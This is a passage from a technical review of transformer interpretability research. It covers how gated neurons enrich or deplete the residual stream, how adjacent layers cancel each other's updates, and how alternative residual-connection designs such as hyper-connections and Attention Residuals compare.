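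| Orthogonal output | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 54.6% |

A conditional neuron writes along the direction its key reads, while its gate reads a different direction. For example, the key and value might both represent "review" while the gate detects that a verb should come next. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, and its key determines the amount and sign. An orthogonal output neuron writes along neither of the directions it reads.

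Gerstner and Schütze describe their cosine threshold of 0.5 as relatively permissive. Two random directions in OLMo-7B's 4,096-dimensional stream would typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so chance does not explain the result. But at a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of the value vector's squared length lies along the key, so an enrichment neuron can write mostly new content. One conditional enrichment neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B fires on "Thailand", and its value vector represents "Buddha" and "Buddhist" as well as "Thailand".

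The threshold also makes "conditional" a loose label, because a neuron's gate and key can be perpendicular and still detect the same concept. For example, a gate of (1, 0) and a key of (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with a concept along (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. A neuron like this can detect the concept more precisely than one whose gate and key are both (1, 0), because it has a large positive coefficient only when both coordinates are positive, while the other is strongly active over half of the plane.

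### Enrichment in the early-middle layers, depletion at the end

The 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B illustrates the general pattern. A quarter of its neurons write along or against a direction they read, and the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are in the conditional enrichment class. The median cosine between key and value is highest in the early-middle layers and falls below zero towards the end. In the last three layers, a new group of neurons appears close to the depletion class.

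In all 12 models, the median cosine starts positive and ends negative across the layers. Even in the late layers, few cosines fall below −0.5, so most neurons there are not depletion neurons. In OLMo-7B as a whole, neurons in the two enrichment classes outnumber those in the two depletion classes by about nine to one.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons perform feature engineering, which includes adding facts about a subject early on, and that depletion neurons perform residual sharpening. They base this on the depths at which the neurons occur and leave ablations for later work.

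Gerstner and Schütze's own counts offer little support for the link between depletion and sharpening. In OLMo-7B, only one of the 410 neurons that met their criteria for suppression neurons was in either depletion class. The rest were proportional change or orthogonal output neurons. The depletion classes also contained 274 neurons that counted as prediction neurons. Depletion neurons and suppression neurons are clearly different, even though the two researchers had to tell prediction from suppression by guessing the usual sign of each neuron's coefficient from its weights, a method they don't consider very reliable.

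The order also differs in older models. Gerstner and Schütze cite a 2024 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who found that neurons with opposing input and output weights in GPT-2 occur mostly in the earlier layers. OPT's token detectors, which suppress the word they detect, also occur in the first half of the layers. Neither model uses gates, and Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have quite a different internal structure. But gating may not be the cause, because the newer models differ from GPT-2 and OPT in many other ways.

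### The neurons for "review" and "again"

Two neurons in OLMo-7B show how far the weights predict behaviour. The first, in layer 28, promotes "review" and related tokens. Its cosine similarities are 0.71 between key and value, 0.50 between gate and value, and 0.53 between gate and key, so all three represent roughly the same concept. When "review" is already a candidate for the next token, the gate and key readings are both positive and the neuron reinforces that prediction. In a sample of 20 million tokens, its coefficient reached 13.75 on the line break after the description of an e-book, just before the word "Reviews", and never went below −2.25.

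The second neuron, in the last layer, belongs to the depletion class. Its value vector points towards "again", while its gate and key both point away from it. The cosine between key and value is −0.85. Since the gate and key are similar, one would expect their readings to have the same sign most of the time. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, counted how often each combination of signs occurs:

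| Gate reading | Key reading | What the neuron writes | Effect on what the key read | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Against "again" | Weakens it | 67.7% |
| Negative | Negative | Slightly towards "again" | Strengthens it | 17.3% |
| Positive | Positive | Towards "again" | Weakens it | 15.0% together with the next row |
| Negative | Positive | Slightly against "again" | Strengthens it | |

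In the most common combination, which looked unlikely from the weights, the key detects "again" while the gate detects evidence against it, and the neuron lowers the score of "again". The next token is often a similar adverb, such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later", so the neuron may help the model choose between such adverbs.

In the second row, the neuron does the opposite of what its class suggests. For example, after "once", both readings indicate that "again" is likely. The gate reading is negative, but Swish still returns a small negative value for moderately negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.28. Multiplying that output by a negative key reading gives a small positive coefficient, so the neuron adds to "again". If the key reading is −4, the coefficient can be as high as 1.1.

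These coefficients never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's overall extremes were −5.12 and 3.48, so a search for its strongest activations would miss them. Small negative gate values seem to matter in other neurons too. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) reports that removing negative values from a selected group of neurons raised perplexity and substantially reduced accuracy on two grammar benchmarks. Raising perplexity by the same amount with other neurons required changing far more of them.

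A depletion neuron can also promote a token by weakening evidence against it. One conditional depletion neuron in layer 29 activates when "these" is absent from the stream and time words such as "today" or "nowadays" are likely. It then writes "these", apparently because "these days" would fit. Geometrically, this is removal, since the neuron reads "not these" and writes the opposite, but it promotes a new candidate in the output.

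Gerstner and Schütze chose the neurons for "review", "again" and "these" expecting them to be easy to interpret, and all of them are in the last few layers. They provide little evidence about the thousands of enrichment neurons in the early-middle layers.

### Whole updates compared with the stream

Csordás and colleagues measured updates on real inputs instead of comparing weights. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each layer, they averaged the cosine between the layer's total update and the stream it received:

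$$\cos(a_l + m_l,\; h_l)$$

They computed the same cosine for the attention and feed-forward updates separately, comparing the latter with the stream after attention.

The cosine was near zero in the first layer, which the researchers take as a sign that the layer brings in information from neighbouring tokens. It was then mostly positive for a short phase and largely negative through the rest of the first half of the network. It changed abruptly to positive near the middle, where the updates shrink relative to the stream. The other Llama and Qwen models they tested had consistent cosine patterns.

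The cosine ignores an update's size, so these signs don't show how much a layer removes. For example, an update 0.3 times as long as the stream, with a cosine of −0.2, would shrink the existing stream by 6% (0.3 × 0.2), but almost all of the update's length would point in new directions. A later update 0.1 times as long as the stream, with a cosine of +0.2, would strengthen it by 2%. The updates of both "erasing" and "strengthening" layers can therefore consist mostly of new writing. The researchers caution that the cosine doesn't measure this new writing and that superposition makes the cosine's sign less reliable.

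The first half may be removing the identity of the current token. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) compared each layer's state with the embeddings of the current and next tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the state resembled the current token until around layer 17 and the next token after that. In one example, the logit lens decoded the state at the word "musical" as "musical" up to layer 20 and as "instrument" from layer 21. A similar switch occurred in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral 7B at somewhat different depths.

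The switch fits a model that removes the old token and then builds a prediction, but the state would also resemble the old token less if new writes merely diluted it. The switch also occurs about two-thirds of the way through Gemma, later than the change of sign in Llama 3.1 70B.

Lys and colleagues then trained small GPT-2-style models that could learn to shrink the old stream before adding a layer's update. The models learned to do this almost only at the last layer, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points on four text datasets. At that layer, however, shrinking the stream is equivalent to enlarging the update. If $\alpha$ is the shrinking factor and $F$ the update, then

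$$\alpha h + F = \alpha\,\big(h + F/\alpha\big)$$

and the final normalisation cancels the $\alpha$ outside the brackets. The gain may come from a stronger last update, and is not evidence that old information gets in the way.

### What skipping a layer changes

Csordás and colleagues also tested which layers depend on each other. They skipped one layer, ran the rest of the model, and measured how much each later layer's update changed relative to its normal size. For each pair of layers they recorded the largest change over all positions and prompts, so that a rarely used connection would still show up.

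Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed the updates made by later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less but changed the model's output about as much. The late layers therefore contribute to the prediction mostly independently of one another, which may help explain why Lad and colleagues could swap neighbouring layers with little loss of performance.

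This independence arises partly because a late update is small compared with the stream, so skipping it barely changes the normalised vector that the next layer reads. The experiment shows that late layers build little on each other's output, but the cause could be this dilution as well as a division of labour between layers.

A second version of the experiment skipped a layer only at positions up to a randomly chosen point in the text and measured the effect only at later positions, so any effect had to travel through attention. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The late layers therefore work mainly on predicting the next token and produce little that later positions use.

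A third experiment tested how long the model needs the information at a given position by replacing the stream there, after a given layer, with an average over many texts and positions. For an arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, the replacement affected the answer in the first half of the model but had little effect in the second. Late layers could therefore overwrite much of what a position contains without harming later predictions, but the positive cosines suggest that, on balance, they don't.

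Qwen 3 32B only partly fits this pattern. Its late layers also have little effect on later tokens, but its early layers hardly build on each other's results from earlier positions. They seem to accumulate information until around layer 40, where a single layer moves most of it to later tokens.

### How far the two studies conflict

The usual summaries, "enrich, then deplete" and "erase, then strengthen", exaggerate the disagreement, because the two studies divide the layers at different points.

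| Depth | Weights of single neurons (Gerstner and Schütze) | Updates of whole layers (Csordás and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| First layers | Differ between models | Near zero, then briefly positive |
| About 25% to 40% | Enrichment at its strongest | Mostly erasing |
| Middle to late | Main group still leans to enrichment | Strengthening |
| Last few layers | Leans to depletion | Strengthening, with larger updates |

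The studies agree for much of the second half of the network. In most layers, the largest group of neurons in the weight study has a positive cosine between key and value, and this cosine falls below zero only in the last few layers. Some models are exceptions, with many conditional depletion neurons in the middle-to-late layers. The studies clearly conflict at about 25% to 40% of the depth and at the very end.

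Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B and report that it follows their general patterns, so a difference in models can't explain these conflicts. The choice of text might matter more, because Csordás and colleagues used ten mathematics problems, while the weight study doesn't depend on any text.

### Testing the explanations

The two measures are related by a formula. Let $\hat{h}$ be the stream that the feed-forward sublayer receives and $\rho$ the number by which RMSNorm divides it, so that $\hat{h} = \rho x$ once the learned weights are folded into the gates and keys. The sign of the cosine between the feed-forward update and the stream is then the sign of

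$$m_l \cdot \hat{h} = \rho \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot k_i)\,(x \cdot v_i)$$

Gerstner and Schütze measured the cosine between $k_i$ and $v_i$, which doesn't appear in this sum. The inputs in real streams are far from evenly spread across directions. If they were spread evenly, the average of $(x \cdot k_i)(x \cdot v_i)$ would be proportional to $k_i \cdot v_i$, and the weights would usually give the right sign.

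Suppose a neuron has the key (1, 0) and the value vector (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between them is 0.6, so it is a type of enrichment neuron. The normalised stream is (1, −2), the gate is open and the coefficient is 1, so adding the value vector gives (1.6, −1.2). This increases the coordinate the neuron reads from 1 to 1.6, but it also shortens the stream from 2.24 to 2.0, and the update has a cosine of −0.45 with the original stream. The neuron counts as reinforcing in the weight study but contributes to erasure in the update study. Both descriptions are correct, because the weight study compares the value vector with a single direction and the update study compares the update with the whole stream.

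The weight study also counts every neuron once, however often it fires. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between a neuron's key-value cosine and how often its gate is open, so neurons closer to depletion tend to be active more often. In a hypothetical layer, 60 neurons have a cosine of 0.4 and gates that are open 10% of the time, while 40 have a cosine of −0.3 and gates that are open 50% of the time. The median cosine is 0.4, but when each cosine is weighted by how often the gate is open, the positive ones add up to 2.4 and the negative ones to −6.

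Depletion neurons are active more often, which could explain why layers full of enrichment neurons erase on balance. But this also worsens the conflict at the end of the network, because if the last layers lean towards depletion, their updates should oppose the stream even more clearly. A few strongly active enrichment neurons could still outweigh many weakly active depletion neurons, however. Negative gate values like those seen in the "again" neuron could also turn some depletion into reinforcement.

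One obvious difference is that the weight study leaves out attention. If attention updates strongly opposed the stream in the first half of the network, a layer's total update could be negative even though its feed-forward update was positive. But Csordás and colleagues describe the same pattern for layers and sublayers, which counts against this explanation. Attention is even less likely to explain the reinforcement in the second half, where its updates shrink more than those of the feed-forward sublayers.

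Alternatively, the cosine may mostly reflect something all tokens share. The stream's direction barely changes from one layer to the next, which Csordás and colleagues attribute to anisotropy, the tendency of a transformer's vectors to point in similar directions. If the streams of different tokens share a large component, an update that enlarges this component has a positive cosine even if it weakens everything specific to the token. The late layers could then strengthen the shared component while depletion neurons remove particular features.

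### An experiment that would decide

None of these explanations has a direct test behind it yet. The formula suggests one, and Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model to use because it appears in both studies. A researcher would run it on mathematics and on ordinary text, record each neuron's coefficient $m_i$, and calculate

$$\alpha_i = \frac{m_i\,(v_i \cdot \hat{h})}{\lVert \hat{h} \rVert^2}$$

This is the coefficient $\alpha$ from He and colleagues' decomposition, calculated for a single neuron. Summing it within each of the six classes in each layer would show which neurons produce the erasure in the first half and the reinforcement in the second. The same calculation for attention heads would cover the rest of the update. Repeating it after subtracting the average stream over many tokens would show how much depends on the shared component. Gerstner and Schütze recorded the activations of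 every neuron in OLMo-7B on 20 million tokens in about five days on a single GPU, so the work is feasible.

The two studies are compatible if enrichment neurons have positive totals in the first half and more active neurons outweigh them. If the enrichment neurons' own totals are negative, the weight classes poorly predict a neuron's effect on the stream.

Testing whether depletion neurons sharpen the prediction requires an ablation. Researchers could switch off the late depletion neurons and, as a control, separately switch off other neurons that write equally large vectors. In each case, they would measure the loss and how much of the earlier writes remains in the stream. If depletion neurons remove features that would otherwise disturb the prediction, switching them off should leave more of those features in the stream and raise the loss.

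Self-repair would complicate this finding. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes neurons that were inactive or opposed a result in the intact model but began to contribute to it as the ablation of other neurons became stronger. A neuron's role depends on what the rest of the model is doing, so partial and complete ablations can lead to different conclusions.

In 2025, Gerstner and Schütze planned ablations of both enrichment and depletion neurons. In *GLUScope*, they cite another of their manuscripts, whose title describes "weakening neurons" as having an "outsize influence". Even if these neurons have a large influence, showing that removal is the reason would require measuring the residual stream before and after they write to it.

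## Adjacent layers that cancel each other's updates (2025–2026)

Comparing layers' updates with one another can show which earlier writes a layer opposes, which comparing an update with the whole stream does not. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* and found that, in many models, each layer's update partly opposes the previous layer's. They suggest that layers add candidate features and the next layer removes the ones that don't fit. A later study traced most of the effect to feed-forward neurons whose gates are closed. These neurons weaken most of what they read, whether or not the previous layer wrote it.

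### Opposing updates in neighbouring layers

Patrawala and colleagues (revised September 2026) took each layer's total update $c_l = a_l + m_l$ and computed the cosine between every pair of updates at the same token, averaged over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text from WikiText. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), updates from neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Updates from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or similar in direction. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect.

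Chance alone would not produce such values. The cosine of two random vectors in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so even a cosine of −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below zero.

Real updates use far fewer directions than that. In the layers with the strongest cancellation, the first 500 to 800 principal directions account for 80% of the variance. A second baseline therefore compares one layer's update at one token with the next layer's update at a different token. These cosines averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.1 is still about three standard deviations below that average.

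The second baseline rules out neighbouring layers writing in fixed opposite directions whatever the text. It doesn't show that the later layer targets particular content, because a layer that weakened everything in its input would also oppose the previous layer's update at the same token but not its update at a different token.

The average of −0.2 also seems too strong. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) ran the released code on Llama 3.1 8B and measured an average of −0.133 over the sixteen pairs where the effect is strongest, and −0.034 over all neighbouring pairs. Only the strongest pairs went below −0.2. On educational web text, the average for Mistral 7B in the corresponding layers was −0.03. The average was positive in two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many feed-forward networks.

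### Training, tokens and sublayers

The cancellation develops during pretraining. Patrawala and colleagues examined seven checkpoints from each of three OLMo models, using a text of about 500 tokens. In OLMo 7B, they found no consistent sign of it after 5% of training. By 21%, or about half a trillion tokens, it had appeared in the middle layers, and it later strengthened and spread. The effect starts at different points in different models. In OLMo-1B, Dam and Gopalakrishnan saw the average cosine turn negative between 33 and 64 billion tokens, 1% to 2% of the way through training.

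To see which tokens this cancellation affects most, Patrawala and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write long answers to 100 requests. For each token, they counted the pairs of neighbouring layers whose updates had a cosine below −0.1. They chose this threshold because it fell in the dip between two clusters of cosines, one near −0.2 and the other near +0.1. A newline had 12.4 such pairs on average, and "sustainability" had 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had high counts, and ordinary English words had low ones. The special token that opens the text had none.

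Dam and Gopalakrishnan suggest that the tokens with high counts depend more on context, since a digit means little without the digits around it. In long documents, each additional 1,000 tokens of context added about one cancelling pair per token. But some of the highest-ranked tokens are weak evidence. "Jul" and "Today" each occurred exactly 100 times, with the same count every time, which suggests that they came from a fixed header before each request. If so, each is one observation repeated 100 times. Position had little effect on the average cosine, which moved only from −0.133 in the first 192 tokens to −0.141 after the first thousand.

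Feed-forward sublayers do most of the cancelling. Their updates oppose those of the previous layer's feed-forward sublayer and of earlier attention sublayers. Attention updates tend to point in similar directions to each other, although they partly oppose earlier feed-forward updates.

### How the next layer responds

Two updates can point in opposite directions without one causing the other, so Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's update before the next layer read it. They replaced the update $c$ with $(1+\alpha)c$, with $\alpha$ from −1 (update removed) to 1 (update doubled), and measured the cosine between $c$ and the next layer's new update.

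The opposition grew roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, so the next layer does respond to the previous one's output. When the researchers removed the update completely, the cosine often became positive, especially in early layers, meaning the next layer wrote some of the missing content itself, which they note resembles self-repair. When they amplified the update far beyond twice its size, the opposition began to weaken.

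They then asked whether the next layer cancels the whole update evenly or only parts of it. For a small change $\Delta$ in its input, a layer's output changes by approximately $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ is the layer's Jacobian. The part of this response that strengthens or opposes $\Delta$ depends only on the symmetrised matrix $\bar{J} = (J + J^\top)/2$. If $\Delta$ is an eigenvector of $\bar{J}$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the amount of $\Delta$ left in the stream after the layer is

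$$(1 + \lambda)\,\Delta$$

An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer cancels the change, 0 means it leaves the change alone, and 0.5 means it strengthens the change by half.

For each update, the researchers selected the 50 eigenvectors along which it was largest. The eigenvalues formed one cluster near −1 and another near 0.5 in 50 cases with cancellation, but a single cluster near 0 in 50 cases without it. The researchers concluded that the next layer removes some parts of the previous update and reinforces others. The 2025 abstract described the corrected part as a small subspace, but the 2026 version describes the reinforced part as smaller.

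Suppose one layer writes (2, 1), and the next has an eigenvalue of −1 for the first coordinate and 0.5 for the second. The next layer then adds (−2, 0.5), which leaves (0, 1.5). This removes the first coordinate, which held 80% of the original write's squared length, and increases the second. The cosine between the two updates is −0.76. If the next layer also writes 10 in an unrelated third coordinate, the cosine rises to −0.15, although the layer cancels just as much as before. The cosine can therefore be only weakly negative even when the cancellation is large.

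However, the 50 eigenvectors account for only a little over 15% of an update's variance. The clusters describe the update's largest components, and the next layer may process the rest differently.

### Propose and reject

Patrawala and colleagues interpret these results with their propose-and-reject hypothesis, in which a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, whose attention heads can gather more context, removes the wrong ones. For example, at "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They say they did not test this hypothesis. Testing it would require identifying the candidate features and checking that the next layer removes the ones that don't fit the context.

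The hypothesis would explain why layers cancel their neighbours' updates so quickly. If layers erased information only to free up space, any later layer could do it after several others had used the information. When the next layer erases an update immediately, only that layer can read the full update.

They also considered whether normalisation causes the effect, but found evidence against it. Normalising a sublayer's input removes information about the stream's length, so the sublayer might write too much when the stream is short, and the next layer might then correct the excess. However, the cancellation persists in Gemma 2, which also normalises each sublayer's output, and in OLMo 2, which normalises only the output. If overshooting were the cause, we would also expect the next layer to shrink the whole update, but it strengthens some parts.

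Cancellation might also be part of how layers gradually refine a prediction. Belrose and colleagues found that, at every layer of the network they tested, the update pointed in a direction that reduces the loss at least 95% of the time. Successive updates towards a target can still oppose each other if each one overshoots. The later layer would then be correcting the size of the earlier update rather than removing wrong features, but we can't tell from the direction of single updates relative to the loss whether layers overshoot.

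### Closed gates that weaken what they read

Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested the selective interpretation more directly, by removing the previous layer's update from the input of the next feed-forward sublayer. This splits what the next layer writes along the previous update into three parts:

$$\text{net} = A + C - D$$

$A$ is what attention writes along the previous update, and $C$ is what the feed-forward sublayer would write along it even if the update were absent. $D$, which the researchers call damping, is how much less the sublayer writes along the update because it is present. All three are fractions of the previous update's length. The table gives averages over the region where cancellation is strongest, excluding the component that all tokens share and the five dimensions with the most extreme values.

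| Model | Attention ($A$) | Feed-forward without the update ($C$) | Damping ($D$) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −0.007 | 0.148 | 0.276 | −0.135 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.006 | 0.135 | 0.177 | −0.036 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (mixture of experts) | 0.005 | 0.190 | 0.118 | 0.076 |
| GPT-2 | 0.140 | 0.179 | 0.141 | 0.178 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.036 | 0.160 | 0.361 | −0.165 |

In Llama, an update of length 10 therefore loses about 1.35 along its own direction in the next layer. Damping alone would remove 2.76, but the next layer writes about 1.4 of the same content anyway. This also explains the positive cosines that appeared when Patrawala and colleagues removed the previous update. GPT-2 damps the previous update too, but it writes more in the same direction than it removes, so the updates reinforce each other. Phi-3-mini shows weak cancellation once the shared component is removed, so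 whether it counts as an exception depends on how one measures the effect.

In models with gated feed-forward sublayers, most of the damping comes from neurons with closed gates. A gate is closed when its reading is negative, but the gate function still returns a small negative number instead of zero, as in the neuron for "again". Suppose a neuron's key and value vector are both (1, 0), and its normalised input has 2 in the first coordinate. If the gate function returns 3, the neuron adds 6 to that coordinate. If the gate is closed and the function returns −0.2, the neuron subtracts 0.4. A neuron that normally strengthens what it reads therefore weakens it slightly when its gate is closed.

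Each closed gate has a small effect, but there are thousands of them. In the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined, between 62% and 83% of gates were closed at a typical token. Between 53% and 91% of the neurons in the middle layers were strengthening neurons. When closed, these neurons accounted for 71% to 140% of the damping of the previous update. The share can exceed 100% because open neurons partly offset this damping.

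These closed gates may help explain why layers with many enrichment neurons can still erase on balance. The explanation is incomplete because damping describes how a sublayer responds to changes in its input, not whether its total update opposes the residual stream.

If the next layer were selectively cancelling particular updates, it should damp a token's own previous update more than similar vectors that don't belong to that token. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by nudging the sublayer's input in different directions. A token's own previous update was damped only 0.88 to 0.99 times as much as the same layer's update from another token. In nine of the ten gated models, its damping was also within 9% of that of a random direction, after they removed the shared component and the extreme dimensions.

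They repeated the Jacobian analysis on Llama 3.1 8B and found that another token's update also produced two clusters of eigenvalues. For the token's own update, 37% of the selected eigenvalues were below −0.75 and 29% were above 0.25, compared with 41% and 16% for the other token's update. The clusters therefore don't show that the layer selects among the current token's features, although the larger share of strengthened directions for the token's own update could reflect some selection. The nudging tests also average over many directions, so they could miss the rejection of a few specific features. Detecting that would require identifying individual features in the update.

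General damping can also explain why only neighbouring layers cancel on average. A feed-forward sublayer two layers later damps the older update 90% to 95% as strongly as the one in the next layer does. But the layer in between has already removed part of that update, and attention adds some of it back, so the average cosine is close to zero.

To test the role of closed gates, Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for another 249 million tokens while gradually reducing the negative part of the gate function to zero. The average cosine between neighbouring layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021, whereas it was −0.170 in a control model given the same training with its gates unchanged. The same happened with Llama-3.2-1B. The gates' negative outputs are therefore necessary for the cancellation in these two models, at least over this much further training. Pythia-160M has no gates, but its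 layers also cancel each other's updates, mainly through active neurons whose value vectors oppose the directions they detect.

Removing the negative outputs raised the loss by 0.165 nats in Qwen and 0.341 in Llama. This could mean that the cancellation is useful, or only that the models had not finished adapting to the changed gates. Small models trained from scratch had about the same loss with and without the negative outputs (3.441 and 3.439), but neither version developed cancellation, so it is still unknown whether cancellation helps a model predict text.

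### Extracting and steering temporary features

If the next layer removes part of an update, a feature found in one layer may have little effect on later ones. A sparse autoencoder trained on that layer doesn't show which features will persist. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that many feature descriptions may fit the text poorly because the features represent updates that the next layer removes. They cite a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues in which a language model rated more than half of the active features as irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text. But an inaccurate description or a badly separated feature would also produce a poor fit, and Patrawala and colleagues did not check whether the poorly fitting features were the ones that disappeared.

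Transcoders may be better suited to temporary writes. They learn to predict a sublayer's output from its input, so they can represent an operation such as "remove this feature when it is present." In a cross-layer transcoder, a single feature can have effects in several layers, so it can represent both the original write and its later cancellation. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this is one reason transcoders have produced more interpretable features than sparse autoencoders.

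Dam and Gopalakrishnan conclude more cautiously that a transcoder in a gated model partly learns the general damping, so a feature that opposes earlier content may be weak evidence of what the model is rejecting. They suggest accounting for the damping before interpreting such a feature as a meaningful correction.

Damping also affects steering, where researchers add a feature's vector to the stream to change the model's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues sometimes had to amplify features to ten times their highest natural value. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that later layers were correcting weaker interventions. In the ten gated models, the next feed-forward sublayer opposed a direction by 15% to 46% of its size on average. A steering vector slightly less than twice as strong would offset even the upper figure, but losses could add up over many layers. If five layers in a row each removed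 30%, only 17% of the vector would remain, and steering would need about six times the strength. The model also partly writes the content of its own updates again, but it may not do this for an artificial vector. Neither study tested these explanations. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the next layer strengthened a fifth to a third of the directions they sampled, so an experiment could compare steering along such directions with steering along those it damps.

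### An explicit erase step

Patrawala and colleagues ask whether cancellation is an efficient solution or a result of the architecture's limits. If layers cancel earlier writes because plain addition gives them no better way to revise the stream, a different residual connection might help. *Deep Delta Learning* builds erasure into the update:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \beta\,(v - k \cdot x_l)\,k$$

The sublayer supplies the direction $k$, which has length 1, and small additional networks supply the target $v$ and the gate $\beta$. If $x_l$ is (4, 3), $k$ is (1, 0), and $v$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the result is (1, 3). The update replaces the 4 with the target and leaves the second coordinate alone, whereas if $\beta$ were 0, it would leave both coordinates unchanged.

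The gains from this rule alone were small. Compared with ordinary addition, it lowered the loss by 0.0061 in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.0014 in one with 354 million, with one training run for each setting. It also slowed training of the smaller model by about 12%. Versions that store four values per stream dimension lowered the loss by up to 0.0244 in the smaller model and 0.0295 in the larger one.

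To isolate the effect of erasing, the researchers removed the term $k \cdot x_l$ and kept everything else:

| Smaller model | Loss with the erase term | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| One value per dimension | 2.8482 | 2.8608 |
| Four values per dimension | 2.8329 | 2.8406 |

The ordinary model's loss was 2.8543. Without the erase term, the model with four values per dimension still achieved almost two-thirds of the total gain, but the version with one value did worse than the ordinary model. Erasing clearly helps within this design, but the comparison doesn't show that its absence hurts an ordinary transformer, because an ordinary sublayer determines both the direction and the size of its update, while a sublayer in this design determines only the direction.

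### Several streams

Hyper-connections give each token several parallel streams, typically four. Each sublayer reads a weighted combination of the streams and writes its output back to them in different amounts, and a separate matrix mixes the streams. With one stream per row of $X$, the update is

$$X_{l+1} = H_{\mathrm{res}}\, X_l + h_{\mathrm{post}}\, F(h_{\mathrm{pre}}^{\top} X_l)$$

where $F$ is the sublayer, including its normalisation. The weights in $h_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $h_{\mathrm{post}}$ control reading and writing, and $H_{\mathrm{res}}$ does the mixing. A layer can avoid old information by giving its stream a low reading weight, without removing it for the layers that still need it.

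*mHC* introduced a version in which the entries of $H_{\mathrm{res}}$ are never negative and every row and column sums to one. Mixing can still erase differences between streams. For example, equal mixing turns streams holding 4 and 0 into two streams holding 2. But mixing can't change the streams' total, because each column sums to one. As in an ordinary residual stream, that total changes only when a sublayer writes to it, so a sublayer has to write something's negative to delete it from the total.

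*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 43-layer model with 284 billion parameters and four residual streams. A typical sublayer read from and wrote to mainly about two streams, and the streams used most changed with depth. The streams also held different content, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40 between them after the first layer.

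When Zhao and colleagues switched off mixing in the last 21 layers, perplexity on web text rose by only 1.9%, compared with 41% when they switched it off in the first 22. In the second half of the network, the model mostly keeps information in separate streams and works almost as well without combining them. Preliminary experiments in *mHC* had found that mixing contributed more to performance than the reading and writing weights, but *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) describes a variant that drops mixing and keeps those weights.

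### Learned weights over earlier updates

Attention Residuals replace the running total with a weighted sum of the embedding and all earlier updates. If $u_0$ is the embedding and $u_i$ is the output of sublayer $i$, the input to sublayer $l$ before normalisation is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\,u_i$$

Each sublayer has its own set of weights, which are positive and add up to one. An early update can have a weight of 0.01 at one sublayer and 0.5 at a later one, so the model can mostly leave it out for a while without deleting it. A version that needs less memory and compute adds up the updates within each block of layers and assigns weights to the block totals.

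The weights are more selective when they apply to separate updates than to running totals. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that the largest weight stays around 0.6 with separate updates but falls to about 0.2 in deep layers with running totals, because neighbouring totals share most of their content.

In *Depth Memory*, González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026) compared these designs, tuning the learning rate separately for each. They also introduced Linear Depth Memory, which keeps the ordinary residual stream and adds a matrix from which later sublayers can retrieve earlier outputs. The table shows perplexity on held-out text (lower is better).

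| Residual connection | 400 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 12.73 | 9.48 |
| Four streams (mHC) | 12.23 | 9.25 |
| Attention Residuals, separate updates | 12.35 | not trained |
| Attention Residuals, blocks | 12.12 | 9.26 |
| Linear Depth Memory | 12.08 | 9.15 |

All the alternatives beat ordinary addition at both sizes. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that some also make better use of additional layers. The study kept models at about 400 million parameters and made them deeper but narrower. Going from 16 to 32 layers raised the ordinary model's loss from 2.759 to 2.782. It lowered the loss from 2.729 to 2.699 with the original hyper-connections and from 2.751 to 2.718 with Attention Residuals over separate updates. Neither mHC nor the less resource-intensive block version of Attention Residuals showed such a steady benefit.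 At 1.6 billion parameters, the original hyper-connections no longer clearly improved with depth.

Developers already use these designs in large models. Wang and colleagues give Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 as examples, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses the block version of Attention Residuals. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream and don't transfer directly to models with several.

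### Whether models need to delete

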